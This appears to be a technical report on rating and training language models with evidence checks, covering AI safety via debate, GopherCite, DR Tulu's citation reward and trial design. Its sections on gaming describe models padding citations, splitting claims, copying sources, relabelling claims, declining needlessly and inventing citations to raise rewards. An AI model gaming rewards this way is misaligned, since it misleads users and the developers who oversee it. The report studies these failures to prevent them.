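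The answer's author must not draw the sample, because they could draw several and report only the most favorable. Suppose the true share is 24%. A single random sample of 200 articles will show a share below 20% about 8% of the time. If the author draws 20 such samples and reports only the lowest share, it will be below 20% about 80% of the time, even though every article in the sample is real. The rater's software should choose the articles after the answer is final.

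Random checks are a poor way to establish that something is absent, because they often miss rare faults. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give the example of a conference schedule in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. A language model claims that the schedule has no conflicts, and an organiser checks requirements drawn at random from a complete list, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. If the schedule violates just one of 100 requirements, each check has a 1% chance of selecting it. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, more than 300 checks have to pass before the chance of accepting a bad schedule falls to 5%. With only 20 checks, the organiser would miss the conflict about 83% of the time.

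The organiser would do better to work through the list in order. Going through all 100 requirements twice takes 200 checks and has a 1% chance of missing a single conflict, if the mistakes are independent. A program that compares every pair of sessions would be better still.

Zhang and colleagues contrast this with multiplying two large tables of numbers, called matrices. A classic test multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of numbers and compares the results. If the claimed product is wrong anywhere, at least half of the possible lists will expose the error, so a wrong product passes five random tests at most about 3% of the time. Random checks work less well for the schedule, where a conflict may affect only one of the possible tests.

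### What longer debates add in theory

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea that an opponent can help a judge with claims that have no certificate. They replace the human judge with a program that can do only quick checks, and ask which questions it can settle with different kinds of help. A check is quick if the work it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.

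| Help the judge receives | Questions it can settle | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those it can answer quickly by itself | P |
| One adviser's evidence | Those where "yes" has a certificate | NP |
| A claim and one reply | Those where one side offers something that survives every possible objection | Σ₂P |
| A debate whose length can grow with the question | Those a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly enormous time | PSPACE |

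A verified quotation belongs in the second row. A claim that a route is the shortest possible belongs in the third row. One side names a route, and the other wins by naming a shorter one.

The fourth row includes exact counts. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes in a huge range. In a smaller version, a debater called Alice claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. Her opponent, Bob, asks for the number in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to 170, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. She then has to divide that half in the same way. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and this one easy test, without counting the primes.

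The same method could settle an exact count of plant articles. With 64,000 of them in alphabetical order, 16 rounds of halving would bring the debaters to one article for the judge to open. A program can more easily count a word like "foam". Halving would be more useful if deciding whether an article counts took judgement, but some articles in a collection that large will be borderline. A losing debater can steer the halving towards one of those, so the debaters should first agree on how large an error matters.

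These results assume perfect play by both debaters, which no real model achieves. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity classes as analogies and name several conditions that a practical debate would have to meet:

- **Lying has to be harder than refuting a lie.** They call this their central claim and say that whether it is true in a given setting is an empirical question.
- **The debaters have to be about equally strong.** Otherwise the stronger one may tell lies that the other can't refute. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half is wrong every time.
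- **The judge has to get the last step right.** People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and they may not follow the terms in a technical argument even when each step is simple.
- **Nobody can fake what the debaters reveal.** The paper's example is a coin flip, which two people can't usefully debate if nobody ever shows the coin.

Software that matches quotations to their source helps only with the last condition. The theory also depends on replies, because a short debate can replace a huge argument only if each side can force the other to defend its weakest point. In the debates that Arnesen and colleagues ran, replies raised judge accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, so those debates don't show that real models can do what the theory requires.

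Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which debaters could present only positive evidence. Two programs were given a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a third program, the judge. The honest program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels revealed in total, the honest program won 88.9% of the games. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8.

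The researchers think the pattern arose because the rules let the programs reveal only pixels with ink on them. An 8 has ink in places where a 5 is blank, so revealing one blank pixel there would have exposed the lie. Quotations likewise cannot show that something is absent from a text. A protocol can fix this by letting a debater submit a search result as evidence, such as "the word 'cracks' appears nowhere in these 34 reports", and having the software rerun the search.

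### Forecasts, value judgements and new reasoning

**Forecasts.** If an answer predicts that traffic will double by 2040, a rater can check the past figures and any calculation based on them. The rater can also require a deadline and a probability, since a prediction without them can never turn out wrong. Once enough earlier forecasts have passed their deadlines, a developer can check whether events the model called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. This is evidence of how well the model forecasts, but it doesn't verify the new forecast.

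A debate about the future can go wrong even when every step is plausible. A debater can predict a chain of ten events, each with a 70% chance given the ones before. The whole chain has only a 2.8% chance of happening, but an opponent who may attack only one step at a time will find nothing badly wrong. Irving and colleagues describe this problem for simulations that involve chance, and they leave it open. The opponent could reply with an equally plausible chain that ends differently, but a dishonest opponent could use the same reply against a sound forecast.

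**Value judgements.** A rater can verify the facts behind a recommendation, and sometimes one fact settles it. In an example from the same paper, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali looks better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Quotations could settle both points about the passport, but they couldn't show whether this traveller would prefer a warm beach to a glacier, so a rater shouldn't mark either preference as supported.

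An answer that proposes a new, unpublished explanation may have no source to cite. The rater can check the facts that the explanation starts from, and tests or proofs can cover some of its steps, but someone has to follow the argument to check the rest. Even an established fact can be hard to support if the model learned it in training and can't identify the source.

A weaker model isn't always a good choice for that job. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one model defended an answer and another questioned it before accepting or rejecting it. The table shows how often the questioner accepted the first answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a harder set across many subjects.

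| Questions | Defender and questioner | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% |

On the harder questions, Haiku's acceptance gave no reason to trust an answer. The researchers suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. The stronger pair did much better, but its questioner still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers. No people took part, so the figures don't show how well a human questioner would do.

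The paper also gives conditions for relying on a series of small checks. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing an error if the claim is false, and the person must be able to carry it out reliably. The paper's guarantees don't cover preferences, creative work, contested judgements, claims whose evidence is unavailable, or claims about how a program behaves on every input. Asking questions about such claims may still be useful, but a run of satisfactory replies doesn't prove them.

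### Rules for unchecked claims

A protocol needs a rule for claims that nobody can check. Without one, a protocol that scores citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, counts these claims as failures. For example, an answer about banning lorries would score 8 out of 12 if it contained eight supported claims and four that no evidence could settle, such as a forecast of the effect on local shops.

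| Rule | Evidence score with the four claims | Evidence score without them | What a model is likely to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as unchecked and leave out of the score | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | To call weak claims uncheckable |
| Score separately for reasoning or usefulness | 8 of 8, plus a second score | 8 of 8 | To argue persuasively |
| Penalise as unsupported | 8 of 12 | 8 of 8 | To leave out advice and forecasts |
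| Forbid | Answer rejected | 8 of 8 | To report only what sources contain |

If claims marked as "judgement" are left out of the score, an answer can still include a recommendation, and readers can see that nobody has checked it. But the answering model could then raise its score by mislabelling factual claims. An answer with eight supported claims and two factual claims without evidence scores 80%, and relabelling those two as "judgement" raises the score to 100%. Someone other than the answering model should therefore classify the claims, before seeing which ones have evidence.

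Irving and colleagues propose rewarding a debater for admitting ignorance only if the debater can defend the admission against an opponent who says the question has an answer. In a rating protocol, an opponent could similarly challenge an "unchecked" label by producing a quotation or test that settles the claim. If the opponent succeeds, the answer should lose credit because it could have supported the claim.

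**Scoring unchecked claims separately** rewards the model for making them good. It works best for forecasts, which a developer can eventually compare with what happened. For value judgements and new reasoning, the separate score is a rater's opinion, and training on it again rewards whatever sounds convincing. Keeping the two scores apart at least lets the developer see which one is rising. If the developer adds them together, strong prose can make up for missing evidence.

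Penalising an answer for missing evidence makes sense when the evidence should exist, as with a date or a court decision. For other claims, the penalty mostly discourages the model from making them. A model can also avoid the penalty by attributing the claim to someone else. No quotation, link or test can verify "Traffic will double by 2040", but a quotation can verify "The county's engineer expects traffic to double by 2040". The second version makes the source of the forecast clearer, but the model can choose whichever expert agrees with it, so the rater has to check what other forecasters expect.

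Forbidding claims that lack this evidence suits narrow uses, such as a tool that looks up drug doses, where an unsupported statement could do more harm than silence. In a general assistant, a ban would remove most advice and distort the rest. A model could cite a source to report that a drug interacts with alcohol, but it often couldn't report that a drug has no known interaction. It would also have to decline more questions. GopherCite could decline a question when the reward model gave its best answer a low score. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, declining just under a third raised the share of good answers among those it gave from 80% to 90%. The improvement came only from leaving harder questions unanswered.

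A protocol can apply different rules to different types of claim. It can penalise missing evidence for claims that need a passage, a calculation or a feasible count, and mark forecasts, value judgements and new reasoning as unchecked and score them separately. When an answer claims that something is absent, it can list what the AI searched so that a rater can check part of the claim.

People should classify at least a sample of the claims, because automated raters are poor at recognising when evidence is insufficient. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that in the second contest based on AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, no system scored above 0.1 on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". It also cites a finding that large models given too little information tend to answer instead of abstaining. A rater model that does this will mark unchecked claims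 as supported or refuted, and nothing in the verdicts will show the developer that some are guesses.

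## Training models on evidence-based ratings

Developers can use evidence-based ratings to train a model in two ways. They can train a reward model on raters' choices, as with GopherCite, or use a program to compute a reward from checks on each answer.

### How GopherCite learned from its raters

Menick and colleagues had no existing collection of good answers with quotations, so they showed Gopher a few examples and had it write tens of thousands more. They then fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 answers that raters had found both plausible and supported, which taught it the format. Next, raters compared pairs of the current model's answers, and the developers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used its scores to improve the next batch of answers. They ran this cycle four times with short factual questions and twice more with questions that need explanations.

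The reward model learned from 33,242 pairs of answers. People had compared the answers in 27,425 of them, and a program built the other 5,817 from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that labels claims as supported or refuted and marks the relevant text. In some of the built pairs, both answers are the same, but one comes with the real evidence and the other with random sentences. The reward model can judge such a pair correctly only by using the evidence. When the researchers rated 50 of the built pairs, they agreed with the program's label 87% of the time.

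The reward model is a 7-billion-parameter model from the Gopher family. It scores answers and also predicts whether raters would call them plausible and supported. Its training gives this prediction the same weight as predicting which of two answers raters prefer. The model's input includes only the evidence that the raters saw, so a qualification in the source's next paragraph can't lower the score. Training on the score therefore doesn't teach GopherCite to avoid quotations that need such a qualification.

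Menick and colleagues used the score both to select answers and to train the model with reinforcement learning. To select an answer, GopherCite writes up to 64 candidates, taking the top pages from a Google search in turn, and shows the user the one with the highest score. The table shows the share of questions for which raters found the answer plausible and supported.

| Method | Short factual questions | Explanation questions |
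|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning and selection | 74.8% (best of 64) | 66.9% (best of 16) |

Selecting among answers raised approval by about 30 percentage points on short questions and 21 on explanations. Reinforcement learning alone added about 10 points on both, but combining the two helped only on explanations. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the answers more alike, leaving less variety to select from. They had also trained on four explanation questions for every short one.

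The combination's 9-point advantage on explanations is uncertain. The test had only 121 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. The researchers also used a different number of samples for each figure, choosing the number that gave the best results in their own comparisons.

For short questions, the same pool of raters supplied training comparisons and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect that pool's rating habits. For explanations, Menick and colleagues recruited new raters to judge the results, and the gain was still large.

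### Declining to answer

GopherCite can output "I don't know" when the reward model scores its best answer below a threshold set by the developer. Declining about 30% of questions raised approval of the remaining answers to about 90% on short questions and 80% on explanations. The reward model's score separated good answers from bad ones better than the probability GopherCite assigned to the answer.

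The table shows how many good answers the threshold discards for 100 questions of each kind, a number these percentages don't give. The counts are calculated from rounded figures.

| Out of 100 questions | Short factual | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers if the system attempts everything | 80 | 67 |
| Good answers among the 70 it still attempts | 63 | 56 |
| Good answers discarded | 17 | 11 |
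| Bad answers discarded | 13 | 19 |

On short questions, the threshold discards more good answers than bad ones, so it is worth using only if the harm from a bad answer is at least 1.3 times the benefit of a good one. On explanations, it is worth using even if the harm is only 0.6 times the benefit. Developers should therefore set the threshold separately for each kind of question.

Because the threshold operates outside training, GopherCite never earned anything for declining and couldn't raise its own reward by avoiding hard questions.

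### A reward computed from checks

GopherCite's reward already had a small automated part, a fixed penalty of 2 for faults such as an altered quotation. Later systems also automate the check of whether the evidence supports the answer.

At first, developers used computed scores to choose training examples. Cao and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Design Choices in Verifiable Generation with Open-source Models*, generated eight answers for each of 4,000 training examples and had an automatic checker score them. Training a model to prefer higher-scoring answers over lower-scoring ones worked better than training it only to imitate the best. After training, selecting among several answers added little for the best models, though it had helped GopherCite a great deal. Quote-Tuning used similar preference training, scoring answers by how much of their text appears in Wikipedia.

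Newer research agents receive a computed reward during reinforcement learning. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, combine existence, support and coverage in one formula. Their agent, also called DR Tulu, cites numbered snippets of text that it has retrieved, and a language model splits the answer into $n$ claims and judges each one:

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.4E + 0.6 \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i \qquad f_i = \frac{2r_ip_i}{r_i+p_i}$$

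- $E$ is the existence term, the share of cited snippet numbers that match a retrieved snippet. It is 0 if the answer cites nothing.
- $r_i$ is 1 if the cited text fully supports claim $i$, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't.
- $p_i$ is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't.
- For a claim without a citation, $p_i$ is 1, and $r_i$ is 0 if the claim needs a citation and 1 if it doesn't. This provides the coverage term.

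If $r_i$ and $p_i$ are both 0, so is $f_i$.

Suppose a user asks for a short history of the fictional Harle Bridge. Two answers make the same four claims, but two of the citations in one answer are made up. In the table, a made-up citation is assumed to earn nothing for support, because the judge has no text to read.

| Claim | Honest answer | $f_i$ | Answer with invented citations | $f_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
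| It opened in 1931. | Full support | 1 | Full support | 1 |
| It closed in 2019. | Full support | 1 | Full support | 1 |
| Rust was the reason. | Partial support | 0.67 | Invented source | 0 |
| Repairs took two years. | No citation | 0 | Invented source | 0 |
| Average of $f_i$ | | 0.67 | | 0.50 |
| Existence, $E$ | 3 of 3 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| **Citation reward** | | **0.80** | | **0.50** |

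The honest answer scores far higher than the other, but a short answer that gave only the opening and closing years, with their citations, would score 1.00, higher than both. The formula defines coverage as the share of an answer's own claims that have the citations they need, so leaving out half the history doesn't lower the score.

### Combining citations with content

To reward complete answers, developers add a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, give the rubric half of the total weight:

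$$R = 0.5R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2R_{\text{format}} + 0.2R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1R_{\text{search}}$$

The other terms reward the expected layout, good citations and sufficient searching. In the next table, every bridge answer gets full marks for format and searching, and the rubric has one point for each of the four claims. The last column shows a possible change, in which a claim earns its rubric point only to the extent that its citation supports it.

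| Answer | Citation reward | Total, rubric ignores citations | Total, rubric requires support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Invented citations | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Short | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average | | 0.87 | 0.72 |

DR Tulu and the agent from Zhu and colleagues both learn through GRPO, which generates several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the rubric ignores citations, the answer with two invented citations scores above the average of 0.87, so training would reinforce it and make the short, fully supported answer less likely. Requiring support for the rubric points reverses this. A low weight on citations can therefore teach a model to invent support for claims that the rubric rewards, even though the citation term penalises invention.

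The example assumes that the rubric's judge accepts all four claims. Zhu and colleagues reduce the risk of the judge accepting false claims by writing their factual criteria from documents. A model divides a broad topic into narrower questions and keeps only those it finds evidence for. It then uses these questions and the evidence to write both the research question and the rubric. A false claim is unlikely to match such a rubric, but a true claim with an invented citation can still match it.

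### Results from research agents

DR Tulu is the best-documented case of training with a citation reward. On a benchmark of scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised its citation precision from 65.3% to 90.5% and its citation recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. OpenAI's research agent scored 77.4% for precision and 43.1% for recall. Ai2 ScholarQA, which runs Claude Sonnet through a fixed series of steps, scored 92.4% and 81.2%, so a developer with a strong model may get better citations by using a good procedure than by training a small model.

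The citation reward may explain only part of DR Tulu's gain, because the main training run used it for only the first 650 steps. Shao and colleagues tested its later effect by continuing training from step 650 to step 1,300 twice, once with the reward and once without. The run with the reward scored 86.4 on the scientific benchmark and averaged 60.6 over four benchmarks, compared with 86.7 and 61.2 for the run without it. Citation precision and recall make up half of the scientific score, so a large fall in citation quality would probably have lowered it noticeably.

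The DR Tulu paper concludes that most of the agent's overall improvement came from the rubric, not the citation reward. But both versions tested had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the comparison can't show whether DR Tulu would have learned to cite well without it. The comparison does suggest that a developer can switch the reward off once the model has learned to cite well, and so avoid having to judge every claim.

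An inexpensive model can serve as the judge. In the main runs, GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and a smaller version of it scored the answers. When Shao and colleagues gave both jobs to Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu started, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3 instead of 59.6. It was 53.9 before reinforcement learning.

Zhu and colleagues report results comparable to DR Tulu's on three benchmarks after 750 hours of processor time for reinforcement learning, which they say is about a thirteenth of what DR Tulu used. Shao and colleagues give 27,000 hours for DR Tulu's final run, which would make it one thirty-sixth, although they used faster chips. Zhu and colleagues credit their results to building questions and rubrics together, so these results are not evidence for the citation term in particular.

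Other projects change what the citation reward measures. The reward in *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) includes a check that the pieces of evidence connect. A 30-billion-parameter agent trained with this reward scored higher on DeepResearch Bench than several agents trained on proprietary data. The published comparison covers qualities such as insight and readability, so it doesn't show whether the citations improved.

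*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a passage of scientific writing originally cited. The model can name only papers that it has retrieved from a scholarly index, so it can't invent one. It earns a reward only for picking the originally cited paper. This is easy to check, but it gives no credit for a different paper that supports the passage equally well. The developers removed the paper containing the passage from the search results so that the model couldn't copy the answer from that paper's bibliography.

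### Ways to game a citation reward

Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward during training didn't always mean better benchmark results. A developer therefore needs ways to detect gaming that don't depend on the reward, and ideally some human ratings kept out of training.

| What the model does | How it shows | Change to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Adds needless citations | More citations per claim, and a smaller share that support anything | Score precision as well as coverage, and stop paying for extra citations |
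| Adds trivial claims that are easy to quote | More claims, but no more of the rubric's points | Count only claims that the answer needs |
| Splits claims to raise the score | More claims per hundred words, with the same facts | Score a list of points fixed in advance, and merge duplicates |
| Copies passages from sources | Long runs of source text outside quotation marks | Deduct for copied runs |
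| Declines questions it could answer | "I don't know" on questions with known, quotable answers | Pay more for a supported answer than for declining |

#### Too many citations

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) gives some evidence on what happens when nobody checks the citations. The study put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open models. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had further training, such as on human preferences. Asking for citations raised the rate of invented ones in the further-trained models but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points.

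Naboulsi also trained a preference model on surface features of the citations, without labels showing which ones were real. It preferred the further-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output had more citations. The study didn't change the reward during training, and Naboulsi acknowledges that the models may simply have been following the instruction to cite. The study therefore shows that a careless reward would favour this behaviour, but it doesn't show that such a reward caused it.

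An experiment with tool calls shows the same incentive during training. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a model learned to call chemistry tools. When the reward counted only how many of the necessary calls it made, the model averaged 18.33 calls per question, although the average question needed 3.15. Only 19.7% of its calls were useful, and in 97% of attempts it ran out of calls before answering. Adding a precision term to the reward prevented this. Although the experiment tested tool calls rather than citations, a reward for citing every useful source has the same flaw.

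A cap also helps. DR Tulu earns a little for searching, but nothing for searches beyond the third.

#### Trivial claims and split claims

To discourage padding, *Eat Your Precision* (2026) scores the whole answer for precision. A program divides the answer into units, and precision is the share of units that are both correct and necessary. Recall is the share of the rubric that the answer covers, and the reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall.

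Suppose a rubric has ten points and an answer covers eight of them in eight units, all correct and necessary. Its recall is 0.8 and its precision is 1. If the model then pads the answer to 30 units and happens to cover one more point, a reward for recall alone would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. But the equally weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall would fall from 0.89 to 0.45, because only 9 of the 30 units are necessary.

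GopherCite may have shown a mild form of this problem. After reinforcement learning, its answers to explanation questions became less plausible as the reward model selected from more samples. Selecting from many samples can evidently favour an answer with good evidence over one that properly addresses the question.

A model can raise any score that averages over its answer's own claims by splitting a supported claim. Suppose three of an answer's four claims have support, which gives a score of 75%. If the model splits one of the supported claims, "Harle Bridge is a 240-metre road bridge that opened in 1931", into separate claims about the bridge's length, use and opening year, five of six claims have support. The score rises to 83%, although the answer contains no new information. DR Tulu's citation formula has this weakness. A rubric doesn't, because its number of points stays the same however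 the model words its answer.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes something close to splitting in a model that writes critiques of answers, though none of these studies measured splitting in citations. Rewarding the model for covering the points in human critiques led it to write far too many critiques. A reward that also counted precision worked for a while, but late in training the model began to repeat itself. Its reward for critiques rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. The developers responded by telling the judge to look for repeated arguments before scoring. A citation judge should do the same, since ten copies of one supported claim would otherwise get a perfect precision score.

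#### Copied passages

An answer copied from its sources will almost always pass a support check. Shao and colleagues identify copying as a way to raise citation precision. To counter new tricks as they appear, their system uses a language model during training to compare several answers to the same question and write new rubric items, including negative ones that deduct points. If some answers copy long passages, the model can add a penalty for copying.

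The paper doesn't report how much copying this prevented. It does report a test on another unwanted behavior, in which a model asked for a survey article began to write Python code. Negative rubric items about irrelevant code made this less common. A developer can measure copying directly by applying a score like Quote-Tuning's to the retrieved pages, excluding marked quotations.

#### Needless abstention

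If a supported answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and an unsupported answer costs $\lambda$, a model gains by answering only when its chance of giving a supported answer is above

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1 for an unsupported answer, the model should answer when its chance of being right is over 50%. With a penalty of 9, it should answer only when that chance is over 90%. A harsh penalty therefore teaches the model to decline many questions it would usually get right. The developer should base the penalty on the harm an unsupported answer does, and track how often the model declines test questions that have a quotable answer.

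### A student project that audited its reward

A small Stanford course project shows how hard it is to rule out gaming. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to cite medical papers from memory. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases, and the reward was

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1\frac{k}{|S|}$$

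where $N$ is the number of references, $k$ is the number of sentences without a citation and $|S|$ is the number of sentences. An answer with no references scored −1. On 40 test questions with four answers each, the share of references that the program couldn't verify fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. An untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters did better, at 68.5%.

Goyal audited the best version for six signs of gaming. The model didn't reuse the same references across questions, repeat them more often within an answer or crowd them into single sentences, and its citation numbers matched its reference list. Most of the improvement came from a drop in the share of answers whose references were all invented, from 39% to 28%.

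The remaining test covered only answers with a positive reward. Before training, these averaged 2.5 references, compared with 7.2 for all answers, so they had scored well by citing little. After training, they averaged 7.5, compared with 7.7 overall. Goyal treats this as strong evidence that the model earned its reward honestly, but the comparison includes only about three answers from before training (1.9% of 160) and four from after (2.5%).

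The model could also have exploited the reward by citing nothing, which scores −1. Apart from the small deduction for uncited sentences, an answer in which a share $h$ of the references is invalid scores $1 - 3h$, which is below −1 when more than two-thirds are invalid. Even the best version averaged −1.31, so the model would have scored higher by leaving out its references. It didn't learn to do so, perhaps because it rarely produced an answer without references during training and so had little chance to discover the advantage.

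Two changes in the model's behaviour also make the gain less useful to readers. The share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal interprets this as the model learning not to invent identifiers, but it leaves readers with fewer direct links to check. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the trained model cited well-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. These off-topic references earned full credit because the reward depended only on whether a paper existed.

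## Measuring how much fabricated support a protocol removes

Goyal's audit shows that a rise in reward doesn't establish whether the answers have become more useful. To find out what a rating protocol does, a team has to compare it with alternatives on the same questions and measure the results separately from the reward.

### A trial with three conditions

The trial compares three rating protocols:

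- **No evidence:** answers don't need any.
- **Unchecked evidence:** answers need evidence, but nobody verifies it.
- **Checked evidence:** answers need evidence, and raters see the results of an existence check and carry out a support check.

The team randomly assigns each rater to a single protocol throughout, because a rater who has seen invented quotations caught by checks may become suspicious of unchecked ones. It then trains a copy of the same model on each protocol's ratings and tests all the copies on new questions. Assessors give every answer the same thorough check, without knowing which protocol's ratings the model was trained on. A simpler version skips the training and compares only the raters' choices, which measures what raters reward but not what a model learns from them.

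The trial needs a condition that demands evidence without checking it, because the demand itself can lead models to invent evidence. Naboulsi estimates that asking for citations raised the share of answers with at least one invented citation from 34% to 74% in models with further training. If checks brought this back down to 34%, a trial that compared only "no evidence" with "checked evidence" would find no difference, even though the checks had removed the 40 percentage points that the demand had added. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations gave 45%, so the trial should also set the same length limit for every condition.

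The questions should include some that no real source can answer. A third of Naboulsi's 900 questions were like this, so any citation offered for them was invented, and the right response was to decline to answer.

| Outcome | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Invented evidence | Share of quotations, links, references and test results that fail the existence check |
| Unsupported claims | Share of claims with no evidence, or with real evidence that isn't sufficient |
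| False claims | Share of claims that experts find to be false after their own research |
| Omitted true claims | Share of points missing from the answer, out of a list fixed in advance |
| Abstentions | Share of questions declined, with answerable and unanswerable questions counted separately |
| Minutes per rating | Median working time, including time spent opening sources |

### Where the invented citations go

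A model that stops inventing citations has to do something else with the claims it had attached them to. This hypothetical example follows 100 such claims from the unchecked condition to the checked one.

| What the model does under checks | Claims | Outcome that gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a real source that supports the claim | 30 | None |
| Cites a real source that doesn't support it | 25 | Unsupported claims |
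| Keeps the claim without a citation | 10 | Unsupported claims |
| Switches to a false claim that a source supports | 5 | False claims |
| Leaves the claim out | 15 | Omitted true claims, if it was true |
| Declines the whole question | 10 | Abstentions |
| Still invents a citation | 5 | None |

Fabricated evidence falls by 95%, but only 30 of the 100 claims end up with the support they lacked. A team that recorded only fabricated evidence would get the same result if good sources had replaced it for all 95 claims that no longer have it.

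The number of invented citations can also fall because a model cites less. When Naboulsi told models that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, the average number of citations per answer fell from 0.87 to 0.46. Even if the share of invented citations had stayed the same, their number would have dropped by almost half.

Training on evidence checks doesn't have to shorten answers, though. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) used an unreliable automatic checker to build training pairs for summaries of hospital stays, with a control on how much each summary covered. The summaries got longer and contained more supported claims, so the model hadn't improved just by leaving things out. The main test covered only 20 patients.

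### Rates per citation and per answer

If a share $r$ of citations is invented and an answer has $k$ citations, the probability that it contains at least one invented citation is

$$1-(1-r)^k$$

If each citation has a probability $r$ of being invented, independently of the others, then 88% of answers with 20 citations contain at least one invented citation when $r$ is 10%, and 18% still do when $r$ is 1%. Reducing $r$ tenfold therefore reduces the share of affected answers only about fivefold.

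The two rates can rank systems differently. The last column below applies the formula to figures from Rao and colleagues.

| System | Links per answer | Apparently invented, per link | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with search | 3.4 | 5.4% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6.4 | 3.0% | 18% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 41.2 | 3.5% | 77% |

OpenAI's research agent invents a smaller share of its links than GPT-4.1, but its reports are far more likely to contain an invented one.

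Invented citations probably cluster, because a model that lacks information about a topic may invent several at once. At the extreme, if one answer in ten contains only invented citations and the rest contain none, 10% of citations are invented and 10% of answers are affected. With a mild correlation of 0.1 between citations in the same answer, a standard model of clustering (the beta-binomial) predicts that 67% of answers are affected, compared with 88% if citations were independent. The team should count affected answers directly and use the formula only for planning.

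### How many answers to collect

Suppose that the team expects checks to reduce invention from 10% to 5% of claims, with one citation per claim. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.95)}{(0.10-0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

independent claims. Claims from the same answer aren't independent, so the team has to multiply this by $1+(k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of claims per answer and $\rho$ is their correlation. With 20 claims per answer and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. Each condition then needs about 1,250 claims, or 63 answers. A pilot can replace the assumed correlation with a measured one.

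Detecting changes in rarer problems takes much larger samples. If a problem falls from 2% to 1% of claims, detecting the change takes about 2,300 independent claims per condition, or about 6,700 if the claims come from answers containing 20 claims each.

Sixty-three answers are also too few to detect most side effects. Each question gives only one observation about abstention, so detecting a rise in abstentions from 10% to 20% takes about 200 questions per condition. A team that chooses its sample size only to measure invented evidence could easily miss that rise and conclude that the checks did no harm.

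If the trial includes training, the number of trained models matters as well as the number of answers. With one model per condition, a difference between conditions could come from random variation between training runs, however many questions the models answer. Naboulsi collected 43,200 answers from twelve models but had only a 73% chance of detecting one of the effects the study was designed to find. Adding three more models raised this to 83%.

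### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

The program or person that checks citations will miss some invented ones and flag some real ones. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of invented citations that the checker flags. Specificity, $Sp$, is the share of genuine citations that it passes. If the checker flags a share $f$ of all citations, the estimated true share of invented ones is

$$\pi = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

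This is the correction described earlier for support checks, applied to checks of whether citations exist. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval and provides code. Its version estimates the share of correct items, so a team can enter genuine citations as "correct" and subtract the result from 1 to estimate the fabricated share.

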